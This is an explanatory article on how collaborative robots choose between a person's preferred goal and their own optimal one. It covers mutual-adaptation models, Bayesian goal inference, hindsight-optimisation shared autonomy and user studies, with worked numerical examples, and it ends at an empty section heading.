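# How a robot should choose between goals when a person prefers a different one

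## The problem: two goals, one task and a person who prefers the other goal

Human-robot collaboration is the study of people and robots working on the same task. Many such tasks have more than one possible goal, and the person may work toward a different goal from the one the robot's software scores highest. The robot then has to either keep to the higher-scoring goal or help the person reach theirs. Between 2016 and 2018, the roboticist Stefanos Nikolaidis and his co-authors developed a family of mathematical models for this choice, which researchers still build on and dispute.

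*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who uses a joystick to steer a robot arm that clears two bottles off a table. The person steers towards the left bottle, but the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy for the arm or because the robot's estimate of the right bottle's position is more certain.

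The other task comes from Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. A person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms, have to turn a table and carry it out of a room. They can turn it so that HERB faces the door (Goal A) or faces away from the door (Goal B). The team does better with Goal A because HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only in that position. An inexperienced partner who doesn't know about the sensor may well choose Goal B.

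In both cases the person lacks a piece of information. In a more recent model, the person misperceives the options instead. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, have the robot score each route past a set of obstacles by its length plus a weighted risk of collision. They model the person as using the same formula with distorted estimates of length and risk. Under this model, any disagreement must come from the person's misjudgement, which simplifies the mathematics but is a strong assumption about people.

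### Goals, modes and rewards

A goal is one of a few end states that complete the task. Each goal has a reward, a number for how good it is to finish there. In their experiment with the bottles, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave one bottle a reward of 11 and the other a reward of 10, so the stakes were fairly low. The optimal goal is the one with the highest reward by the robot's measure, which may or may not be right. The preferred goal is the one the person sets out to reach.

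A goal is only an end point, and the arm can reach the left bottle by many paths. It might curve out early, or go straight ahead and turn late. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot could meet, and a mode, or modal policy, is a policy that leads to one particular goal. For the table, the mode for Goal A is to keep turning clockwise, and the mode for Goal B is to keep turning counterclockwise. For the bottles, a mode spreads probability over several actions, so it covers all the reasonable paths to one bottle.

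At any moment, the person and the robot each follow one mode. The person cannot see the robot's mode and has to guess it from how the robot has just moved. This guess, the perceived robot mode, can easily be wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm that has correctly inferred that its user wants a tissue and takes the most efficient path to it. The same direction could also lead to a cup, so the user does not know whether to keep steering or let go of the joystick.

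Rewards also lose value with delay. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward $R$ that arrives after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t R$. The robot's aim is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(t).$$

This sum also equals the total reward an agent would expect if the run had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). Discounting matters a lot when two goals are close in value. Suppose the bottle worth 11 takes one step longer to reach than the bottle worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still the better target, since $11 \times 0.99 = 10.89$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value drops to 9.9, so the bottle worth 10 is better.

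### Planning when part of the situation is hidden

The standard way to combine these pieces is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent in an MDP always knows what state it is in, but it may be unsure what its action will do.

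The robot arm knows where its own hand is but not which bottle the person wants. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this kind of uncertainty. The agent cannot observe the state directly, but it receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. It uses them to maintain a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and its policy maps beliefs to actions.

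Take the two bottles, with made-up numbers. Suppose a person who wants the left bottle pushes the joystick left with probability 0.6, forward with probability 0.3 and right, by mistake, with probability 0.1. A person who wants the right bottle does the mirror image. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 for each. After every input, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal $g$ by the probability of the input $a$ under that goal, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

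$$b'(g) \propto P(a \mid g)\, b(g).$$

A push forward doesn't change the robot's belief, because both kinds of person push forward equally often. A push to the left raises the belief in the left bottle to $0.30/(0.30+0.05)$, or about 0.86, and a second push to the left raises it to 0.97. If the person's hand then slips to the right, the belief falls back to 0.86 and the left bottle remains the best guess. A robot that treated each input as the person's choice of bottle would have switched bottles at the slip. People overshoot with joysticks and correct themselves, which is one reason Nikolaidis and colleagues give for using a belief.

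Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use the same kind of update over a finite list of goals. They point out that a person's actions can fit more than one goal for a long time. For example, a cook who mixes batter may be making pancakes or muffins. They also assume that the person never changes goals during the task. The models of Nikolaidis and his co-authors don't make this assumption, because they are meant to capture the possibility that the person switches to the robot's goal. The person's adaptability is the probability that they switch at a given step, and the robot has to infer that too.

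The POMDP framework suits this problem well because, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, it does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Nearly every action does some of both. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the bottles. The arm first moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both bottles, and the robot watches whether the person keeps pushing left or follows the arm's motion. The robot chooses this move by maximising expected reward, without a separately programmed testing phase.

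The drawback of keeping a belief is the computation it requires. A belief needs one probability for every state, and the space of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. But a robot can usually observe part of the state. The mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) splits the state into a part $x$ that the robot sees and a part $y$ that it must infer, and keeps a belief only over $y$. Ong, Png and colleagues, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, illustrate this with an underwater vehicle that could be at any of 100 horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, which makes 12,500 states. If the vehicle has a good pressure sensor and a gyroscope, it can measure its depth and orientation, and only the 100 positions need probabilities.

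The bottle task is tiny by comparison. Its model has 520 states, which combine 52 observable states with two possible modes for the person and five possible levels of adaptability. Only the mode and the adaptability are hidden, so the robot tracks ten probabilities. In the table task, the robot can tell the person's mode from the direction they turn, so only adaptability is hidden and the robot tracks five probabilities. The form is still in use, and *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) splits its state into the same two parts.

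### Who can move the world

Unlike the bottle task, carrying a table is a joint-action setting, in which both partners' actions change the state of the world. If the person and the robot push in opposite directions with equal force, the table stays where it is. So even a robot whose only objective is to finish soon has a reason to give way to a stubborn partner. If the two table goals have rewards of 11 and 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, insisting on the better goal gives a higher discounted reward than giving way at once if the person comes round within nine lost steps, but a lower one if it takes ten.

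Steering the arm is a case of shared autonomy. In the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the person's joystick input is evidence of what they want, but only the robot's actions move the arm. A robot that maximised task reward alone would ignore the joystick and go to the right bottle every time. In the table task, disagreement lowers the reward by stalling the table, but here it would not. Their reward function for shared autonomy therefore includes an explicit penalty for disagreement, which the table task does not need.

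Other researchers use the term "shared autonomy" more broadly. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) applies it to any control method that combines the user's input with the robot's own actions to achieve the user's intended goals. (That definition already sides with the user about which goal to pursue.) A common way to combine them, which Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, also use, is to blend the two commands into a weighted average:

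$$a = w\,a_R + (1-w)\,a_H,$$

where $a_R$ is the robot's command, $a_H$ is the person's and $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Unless $w$ is 1, the person's push reaches the arm directly. A blended arm is thus somewhere between the bottle task and the table task, and results from the 2017 model do not automatically apply to it.

The stalled table is also an idealisation. Participants in the 2017 table experiment clicked buttons and watched videos, and the table stood still because the software was written that way. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, had 24 people carry a light stick past an obstacle with a real mobile robot. When the robot and the person tried to pass on opposite sides, the result was often a collision. Their controller, which moved in ways that made the intended side clear early, succeeded in 98.6% of trials, compared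 with 88.9% for the same controller without that feature. Some apparent clashes of preference therefore probably occur because the partners have not yet noticed what the other is doing, and a robot that treats every opposing push as a considered preference will misinterpret some people's actions.

### Three simple answers

The robot could always insist on the optimal goal, whatever the person does. In the bottle task, this fixed policy earns the highest possible reward every time, by definition. But people who find that a robot ignores them may lose trust in it and stop relying on it, or stop using it, and then its better choice of bottle brings no benefit. One participant in the stick-carrying study called the controller without the communicative feature "a bad teammate that only does what they think is right", although its designers had not built it to insist on a side. It took the efficient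 path without signalling.

The robot could instead always follow the person. This is called one-way adaptation, and it has been the usual approach in assistive robotics. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe it as a leader-assistant model, in which the robot's reward function is the same as the person's. It avoids conflict over goals, but performance suffers whenever the person chooses badly. People sometimes pick a grasp that lets the object slip, or stack something heavy on something fragile. A robot that always follows the person also can't act on information that the person lacks.

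The remaining option is to let the choice depend on the person, which is what Nikolaidis and his co-authors mean by mutual adaptation. The robot insists on the optimal goal if this person is likely to switch to it and yields if they are not. Unlike a fixed policy, this requires the robot to predict how a particular person will respond to being contradicted. Because the robot has not met the person before, it has to learn this during the task, and the most direct way is to disagree with them and see what happens. The robot loses the person's trust if it overestimates their willingness to switch, and performance suffers if it underestimates it.

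Mahmud and colleagues use a cruder version of the same idea. Their robot leads until its estimate of the person's stubbornness rises past a threshold, then follows the person for the rest of the task. In one simulated run, the robot gave up the lead at step 42. By then the pair had travelled so far along the robot's route that the person preferred it too. I hesitate to call this persuasion, because the robot had only made the alternative less attractive.

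### What the robot knows in advance

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which goal is better. In the models, the robot has a list of goals, the reward for each and a mode that leads to each, but it lacks knowledge of the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that advanced robots increasingly have information that people do not. HERB's view of the door is a fair example.

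The bottles are a less convincing example. In the experiment, the two bottles stood symmetrically on the table. The researchers asked each participant which one they wanted the robot to grab first, then made the other one optimal. The papers also give different reasons for the ranking. In one, the left bottle may be too heavy to be a good choice, while in another, the right bottle is better because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The mathematics works equally well with either reason, since it uses only the numbers.

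Later work has relaxed parts of this setup. Fu and colleagues replace the fixed list of goals with a large language model that generates new candidates as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can join the list once the oven is open. Their robot helps with whichever goal the person seems to want, without ranking the candidates. Yang and Mavrogiannis object to having the robot rank goals, because it may not be the partner better equipped to guide the other.

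The 2017 models do not account for that possibility. The robot's belief in them covers only the person's mode and adaptability, not the task. If someone keeps pushing left because they can see a crack in the right bottle, the robot will lower its estimate of their adaptability and may go along with them as a result, but it will not change its rating of the two bottles.

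## Assistance: inferring the person's goal and helping to reach it

Even a robot that always follows the person has to work out the person's goal. A push on a joystick gives only a direction, and several objects on a table may lie roughly that way. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) turned this into an optimisation problem. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it on harder tasks. The robot minimises cost, which is reward with the sign reversed.

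Let $V_g(x)$ be the cost-to-go, the total cost of getting from the robot's present position $x$ to goal $g$. If the robot knew the person's goal, it would choose the actions that reach it at the lowest total cost. Since it doesn't, it weights the cost for each goal by $b(g)$, its belief that the person has that goal in mind. Assistance here means minimising the resulting expected cost.

### From inputs to a belief

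The belief comes from the same Bayesian update as in the two-bottle example, where the probabilities of each push were made up. Javdani and colleagues derive them from a cost function, using a method called maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. The method assumes that people try to keep their costs low but don't do so perfectly. The probability of a whole sequence of inputs $\xi$ falls exponentially with its cost:

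$$P(\xi \mid g) \propto e^{-\text{cost}_g(\xi)}.$$

For a single input $u$, the approximation that ran on the robot is

$$P(u \mid x, g) = e^{V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)},$$

where $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of making that input now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The difference between $Q_g$ and $V_g$ is the cost that the input wastes. A push straight at the cup wastes nothing if the person wants the cup. If the same push would waste two units of cost for someone who wanted the canteen, it favours the cup by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

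The robot should count only the person's inputs as evidence of their goal. Comparing the arm's starting and current positions would be simpler, but the arm's position partly reflects the robot's own help. A robot that thought the person was slightly more likely to want the cup would move towards it, and that movement would then make the robot more confident that they wanted the cup.

### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

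An exact plan would have to cover every belief the robot might later hold, which is intractable when positions and movements are continuous. Hindsight optimisation, also called QMDP, avoids this by scoring each robot action $a$ as if the goal will be revealed after the next step:

$$Q(b,x,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a).$$

The robot solves the problem separately for each goal, as though it were certain of that goal, and averages the results. The resulting cost-to-go is optimistic because it assumes the robot is about to learn the goal, and a robot that knows the goal can do at least as well as one that doesn't. Because of this assumption, the calculation gives no value to finding out the goal, so the robot never makes a move merely to see how the person reacts.

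Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits a person at a joystick, who is constantly supplying information anyway. They add that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers to query. The shortcut is also fast enough to update the belief and the robot's action 50 times a second. To run this fast, the robot also assumes that the person will let go of the joystick and leave the rest to the robot. This assumption is false for most users most of the time, but it means the robot doesn't have to predict their future inputs.

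Suppose two bottles stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The table compares two 10 cm moves, using the remaining distance as the cost. Its last two columns give the expected distance when the probability that the person wants the left bottle is 0.5 and when it is 0.86, the value after one push to the left in the earlier example.

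| Move | Distance left to left bottle (cm) | Distance left to right bottle (cm) | Expected, belief 0.5 | Expected, belief 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Towards the left bottle | 40.0 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 41.1 |

Even when the robot has no idea which bottle the person wants, it can move more than 7 cm closer to both. Once its belief in the left bottle passes about 0.70, it does better to turn left. The real method can also choose directions in between. If the hand were on the line between the bottles, moving towards one would take it away from the other, so the robot could not help at all at a belief of 0.5. It would help more as the inputs favoured one side.

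### The usual alternative: predict, then blend

Many systems predict the single most likely goal, plan for that goal alone and blend the resulting command with the person's. The weight on the robot's command rises with its confidence. Javdani and colleagues took their comparison system from earlier work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. Its confidence depends only on $d$, how far the hand is from the closest target:

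$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right),$$

Confidence is therefore zero beyond the cut-off distance $D$ and reaches 1 at the target. If $D$ is 30 cm, the person in the bottle example would get no help for at least the first 20 cm, even though a push straight ahead would have been useful whichever bottle they wanted.

Blending can also be unsafe. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found simulated cases in which the person steered safely past one side of an obstacle, the robot planned a safe path past the other side, and averaging the two made the robot hit the obstacle.

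*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes Bayesian goal inference followed by confidence-weighted blending as the standard pipeline, though its own robot command averages over all the goals, weighted by their probability. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) infer the goal from the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion. They set the robot's level of autonomy by the entropy of the belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the goals. Participants reported a strong sense of control and a low workload. But a rule based on entropy alone would give the robot the least autonomy at a belief of 0.5, where the table shows a move that helps with both bottles.

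### Faster, but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people with robotics experience. Each person used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system, and half of them used blending first. They finished sooner (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimisation.

People were expected to prefer hindsight optimisation for that reason, but they didn't. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), their average preference was 2.90. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.90 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.10. Neither result was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people, but participants reported feeling significantly more in control with blending. One acknowledged being faster with hindsight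 optimisation but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

The recorded movements suggest one reason. Some people who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and pushed only to correct it, while people who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In one recorded case, the person's inputs would have opposed the robot's help even if the robot had known the right object. Better goal inference would not fix this, because the conflict was over how to reach the goal.

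In a harder task, the preference was reversed. Javdani and colleagues had 23 able-bodied people use a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep pressing a button to switch between pairs. Each person tried four methods, five times each: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself.

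Hindsight optimisation took 18.5 seconds on average. Blending did not help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because its predictor could not tell which bite the person wanted until they had done the tedious part, turning the fork to face down. Users ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control with it. The timing of the help probably matters here as much as the difficulty of the task, as the paper notes. In the grasping study, blending had helped near the object, where people needed it.

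Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, but people tended to rank it below direct control. One participant wrote, "It did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". A robot that knows nothing about a person's food preferences therefore has good reason to infer the goal instead of choosing one itself.

Recent studies have found the same conflict between speed and control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, the experience of controlling what happens around them. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate robots at four levels of autonomy for household tasks. People largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted on its own. For risky jobs, such as making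 a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that left them in control.

People may dislike assistance partly because some of it is bad. In the study by Fu and colleagues, 11 of the 12 users preferred the researchers' own assistant to direct control and to two other assistants. Users complained that one of those two "often resisted their inputs" and that the second kept interrupting with the wrong goal.

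### When the person changes their mind

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays fixed during the task, but they allow the person to change how they reach it, for example by gripping a cup from another side. With this assumption, the update rule makes the robot slow to recognize a new goal. In the earlier example, each push to the left multiplied the odds of the left bottle by six, so after five pushes the odds are 7,776 to 1. A person who then changes their mind has to push right five times just to return the odds to even.

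One remedy is to let the goal change with a small probability at every step. Before each update, the robot moves a little of its belief from each goal to the others:

$$b'(g) \propto P(u \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b(g').$$

If the robot assumes a 5% chance per step that the person switches goals, five pushes to the left raise its belief in the left bottle to about 0.99. One push to the right then lowers it to 0.72 and a second to 0.28, so the robot follows the change after two pushes. However, a single slip of the hand now makes the robot much less certain.

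Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest such a switching probability for another reason. They ran a search algorithm over thousands of simulated scenes to find failures of hindsight optimisation. In one, a bottle stood close behind another, and the simulated person steered almost perfectly towards the far one, but the arm got stuck at the near one. In the software they tested, the cost per step shrinks near a target, so as the arm approached the near bottle, the robot assigned a very high probability to that bottle being the person's goal. The robot's pull towards it then cancelled the person's gentle pushes. A full-strength push freed the arm, so a real user would eventually reach the far bottle, but would have to "fight" the robot to do so.

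Longer tasks add another difficulty, because some of what the person did before changing their mind may still be useful. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns doing the steps of a recipe. If someone who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot checks whether the actions it has been tracking still fit any recipe it knows. If they don't, it infers that the person's goal has changed and drops past actions, starting with the most recipe-specific, until the remaining ones and the new action fit a single recipe.

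The researchers tested this on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with simulated people who changed their minds at most once. After a change, the robot corrected its guess sooner than one using a recursive Bayesian filter with a switching probability, and it wasted fewer steps. This held even when the simulated people made a mistake on one step in ten. The only physical test was a demonstration in which one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to plan each action, which is fast enough for taking turns while cooking but far too slow for joystick control.

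### Making the goal show

Part of that advantage may come from a different feature: the robot also chose actions that would lead the person to reveal the new goal. Ghose and colleagues examined this idea more closely in their 2026 study, using tasks in which the goal stays fixed. They look for critical decision points, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. Their score for a situation $s$ adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals,

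$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_i$ gives the probabilities of the person's next action under goal $i$ and $D$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. In the cooking task, the score also takes account of what has happened so far.

Suppose the ingredients on the counter would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, which is useful whichever one the person makes. It leaves the kale to the person, who puts it in the pan for a stew or in the bowl for a salad.

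In simulations of 30 recipes that needed 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner took 0.70 extra steps. They took 11.0 extra steps when the robot updated its belief without steering the person, and 7.02 when it sought information more directly. In the latter case, the robot sometimes fetched things the recipe didn't need, such as an onion for a smoothie. The idea also worked in hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker caught a hider controlled by a researcher in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than a seeker that simply closed in.

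These results don't refute the case for hindsight optimisation, because steering an arm to where the person's inputs would reveal most about their goal could take it off course, whereas fetching a shared ingredient loses no progress. The experiments don't show whether people would mind being steered in this way, since every cook was either simulated or one of the researchers.

### When the person steers towards a bad goal

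None of these methods evaluates the goal itself. The kitchen robots don't rank the recipes, and the expected cost in hindsight optimisation has no term for whether a goal is worth reaching. Nikolaidis and colleagues single out the assumption behind this, that the user is always right about the goal. Their two counterexamples, the unstable grasp and the heavy item on a fragile one, are quite different.

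Assistance can cope with the unstable grasp. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the unstable grasp is 20 cm away and a firm grasp on the same bottle is 30 cm away. A cost based on distance alone favours the unstable one. If dropping the bottle adds a cost of 40, and the unstable grasp fails half the time while the firm one fails one time in twenty, the expected totals become 40 and 32, so the robot helps the person towards the firm grasp. The person still achieves their goal, which was only to pick up the bottle. The designers need to know which grasps are unstable for this to work.

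The heavy item is a harder case because the person's goal is itself the bad outcome, so there is no safer route to it. Each push towards the fragile item raises the robot's belief that the person wants to put the heavy item there, and better inference only makes the robot help them do so sooner.

Arguably, the person's real goal is to put everything away unbroken, and the robot should help with that, but it would have trouble identifying this goal through maximum-entropy inference. The method allows for slips of the hand, and steady pushing towards the fragile item doesn't look like a slip. Someone who doesn't know that the lower item is fragile makes the same inputs as someone who doesn't care, so the robot would need a model of what the person knows to tell them apart.

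The robot could instead keep aiming for a better place for the heavy item. Javdani and colleagues assume that people choose their inputs without regard to the robot's help. If so, the robot should expect them to push back for the rest of the task. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which a person may switch to the robot's goal, is more general, but object that it is intractable for continuous movements. The bottle task avoids this problem by using a small set of discrete states.

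## Adaptability: how likely the person is to take up the robot's goal

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which uses a single number, a person's adaptability $\alpha$, to predict how they will respond when a robot disagrees with them. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on people and machines that adjust to each other, still cites it as an example of the models that guide mutual adaptation.

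### Switching or staying

In principle, a person could base each action on everything that has happened since the task began. That history grows with every step, and a robot can't plan for every possible history. Nikolaidis and his co-authors simplify the problem with an idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Game theorists had already used this idea to model players who remember only recent moves. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model likewise assumes that a person considers only the last $k$ steps.

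The simplest version applies when both partners can tell each other's mode from their actions, as in the table task. The person looks back over the last $k$ steps and takes the robot's most frequent mode, $m_R$, as the robot's current mode. Their own most frequent mode over the same steps is $m_H$. If the two differ, the person's next mode $m'$ follows the rule

$$P(m') = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m' = m_R \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m' = m_H. \end{cases}$$

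The full model also assigns a small probability $\varepsilon$ to actions that fit neither mode. When one occurs, the robot does not change its estimate of $\alpha$, but it counts the action when it next infers the person's mode.

Someone with $\alpha = 0$ never switches, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ switches straight away. For values in between, a person takes an average of $1/\alpha$ steps of disagreement to switch. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the average is four steps, and the person has a 32% chance of not having switched after four. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the chance of not having switched after four steps is 0.4%.

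These are strong assumptions. They mean that a person is as likely to switch after the tenth disagreement as after the first, no matter how much they care about their goal or how good the robot's goal is. They also mean that the person never proposes a third option, and that someone who has just switched to Goal A would switch back to Goal B with the same probability if the robot turned toward it.

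### Estimating adaptability from refusals and switches

The robot's belief covers five levels of adaptability: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each level starts with a probability of 0.2. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that these five levels were enough to capture the behaviour they saw in the table task.

When the person and the robot disagree, a person with adaptability $\alpha$ sticks to their own mode with probability $1-\alpha$. If the robot sees the person do this, Bayes' rule multiplies the five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives a new belief of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the person switches instead, the multipliers are the values of $\alpha$, and the new belief is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

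| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Refused once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refused twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Switched once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Refused, then switched back and forth no further | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

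The mean is also the robot's prediction of how likely the person is to switch the next time they disagree. A single refusal halves it and rules out $\alpha = 1$ for the rest of the task, since a fully adaptable person would never refuse. Similarly, one switch rules out $\alpha = 0$. These conclusions can be too hasty, because a real person might refuse once only because they were not paying attention.

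When the partners agree, the belief stays the same, because a person who is already following the robot's mode has nothing to switch to.

With so few observations, the starting probabilities matter a lot. In his thesis, Nikolaidis replaces the equal weights with weights learned from earlier participants. He estimates each participant's adaptability as

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{number of switches to the robot's mode}}{\text{number of disagreements}},$$

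so someone who switches after four disagreements scores 0.25. The share of participants at each value then becomes the starting belief for new partners. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of people have $\alpha = 0$, 20% have $\alpha = 0.5$ and 40% have $\alpha = 1$. The mean is still 0.5, but after one refusal it drops to 0.1 instead of 0.25. If most people are either very stubborn or very flexible, one refusal is nearly enough to tell them apart.

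The robot used to collect these data never gave way, so participants could finish only by switching to its goal. The scores therefore measure how long people hold out against a robot that never gives way, and people may respond differently to one that sometimes does.

### How far back the person looks

$k$ affects how the robot interprets the person's actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried $k = 1$ in an online pilot study of the table task with 30 people. Most were satisfied with the robot, but some were very unhappy. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians who step to the same side to let each other pass.

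One of their examples shows what went wrong. The person prefers Goal B and the robot prefers Goal A.

| Step | Person turns towards | Robot turns towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | – |

At step 2 the person refuses to switch. At step 3 both partners give way at the same time, so they still disagree. At step 4 the person goes back to Goal B, and the robot has to interpret this.

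With $k = 1$, only step 3 counts. The person was then turning towards A and the robot towards B, so the person's return to B looks like a switch to the robot's mode. With $k = 3$, the person's most frequent mode over the first three steps is B and the robot's is A, so the same action counts as a refusal. Starting from equal weights, the mean estimate of $\alpha$ after step 4 is 0.575 with $k = 1$ and 0.425 with $k = 3$. The robot with the longer memory then gives way, while the one with the shorter memory keeps turning towards A even though the person insists on B, because it has mistaken their stubbornness for adaptability.

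Nikolaidis and colleagues used $k = 3$ in their main table experiments for this reason. But the robot's state must include both partners' modes at each remembered step. With two modes, there are $4^k$ possible combinations for every position of the table: 4 for $k = 1$, 64 for $k = 3$ and 1,024 for $k = 5$. The table model with $k = 3$ has 734 observable states, or 3,670 once combined with the five values of $\alpha$. The planning software they used can handle hundreds of thousands of states, but the number of states would grow quickly in a task with more goals.

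A long memory also makes the robot slower to recognise a real change. If someone who has been turning towards B switches to A and stays there, two of their last three actions are still towards B after the first turn towards A, so the robot counts the second turn as another switch. This does little harm here, but with a larger $k$ the robot would take longer to drop the old mode.

In the bottle task, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that a memory length of $k = 1$ was enough because most people who changed their preference did so in response to the robot's last movement. The right memory length seems to depend on the task, and in both cases the researchers chose it by observing how people behaved.

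### When the person has to guess the robot's mode

For the bottle task, the model also has to describe how the person guesses the robot's mode. In this shared-autonomy version, the person compares the robot's last $k$ movements with what each mode would produce. If $m(x_i, a_i)$ is the probability that a robot following mode $m$ would take action $a_i$ at position $x_i$, the probability that the person attributes mode $m$ to the robot is

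$$P(m \mid \text{last } k \text{ steps}) \propto \prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t} m(x_i, a_i).$$

This is the perceived robot mode, expressed as a probability. The chance that the person switches to a different mode $m$ is then

$$\alpha \, P(m \mid \text{last } k \text{ steps}).$$

Suppose the robot's movements follow the same probabilities as the joystick pushes in the earlier bottle example (0.6 towards its bottle, 0.3 forward and 0.1 the other way). If the robot moves right and $k = 1$, the person assigns a probability of $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or 0.86, to it going to the right bottle. Someone who wants the left bottle and has $\alpha = 0.75$ then switches with probability 0.64. If the person considered two such movements, the probability assigned to the right bottle would rise to 0.97 and the chance of switching to 0.73.

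The person's response is also harder to interpret, because if they push left after the robot has moved right, they may be refusing to switch, may have misread the robot's movement, or may have switched and then slipped. The robot therefore updates a joint belief over mode and adaptability. The table shows the result of one push to the left, assuming that beforehand the robot was sure the person wanted the left bottle and gave equal weight to the five values of $\alpha$.

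| Robot's movement | Perceived probability of right bottle | Chance of switching if α = 0.75 | Mean estimate of α after a push left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Forward | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In the table-carrying model, one refusal lowers the robot's mean estimate of the person's adaptability from 0.5 to 0.25. Here, one refusal lowers it only to 0.36, or to 0.43 if the robot moved forward. A movement that clearly shows the robot's goal thus makes the person more likely to switch and gives the robot better evidence about their adaptability.

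Under this formula, however, someone with $\alpha = 1$ who was heading for the left bottle has a 50% chance of switching to the right one after a forward move, even though moving forward gives no hint of which bottle the robot wants. An uncertain person would more realistically keep their own goal until the robot's movements clearly pointed to a different one.

### Is adaptability a stable trait?

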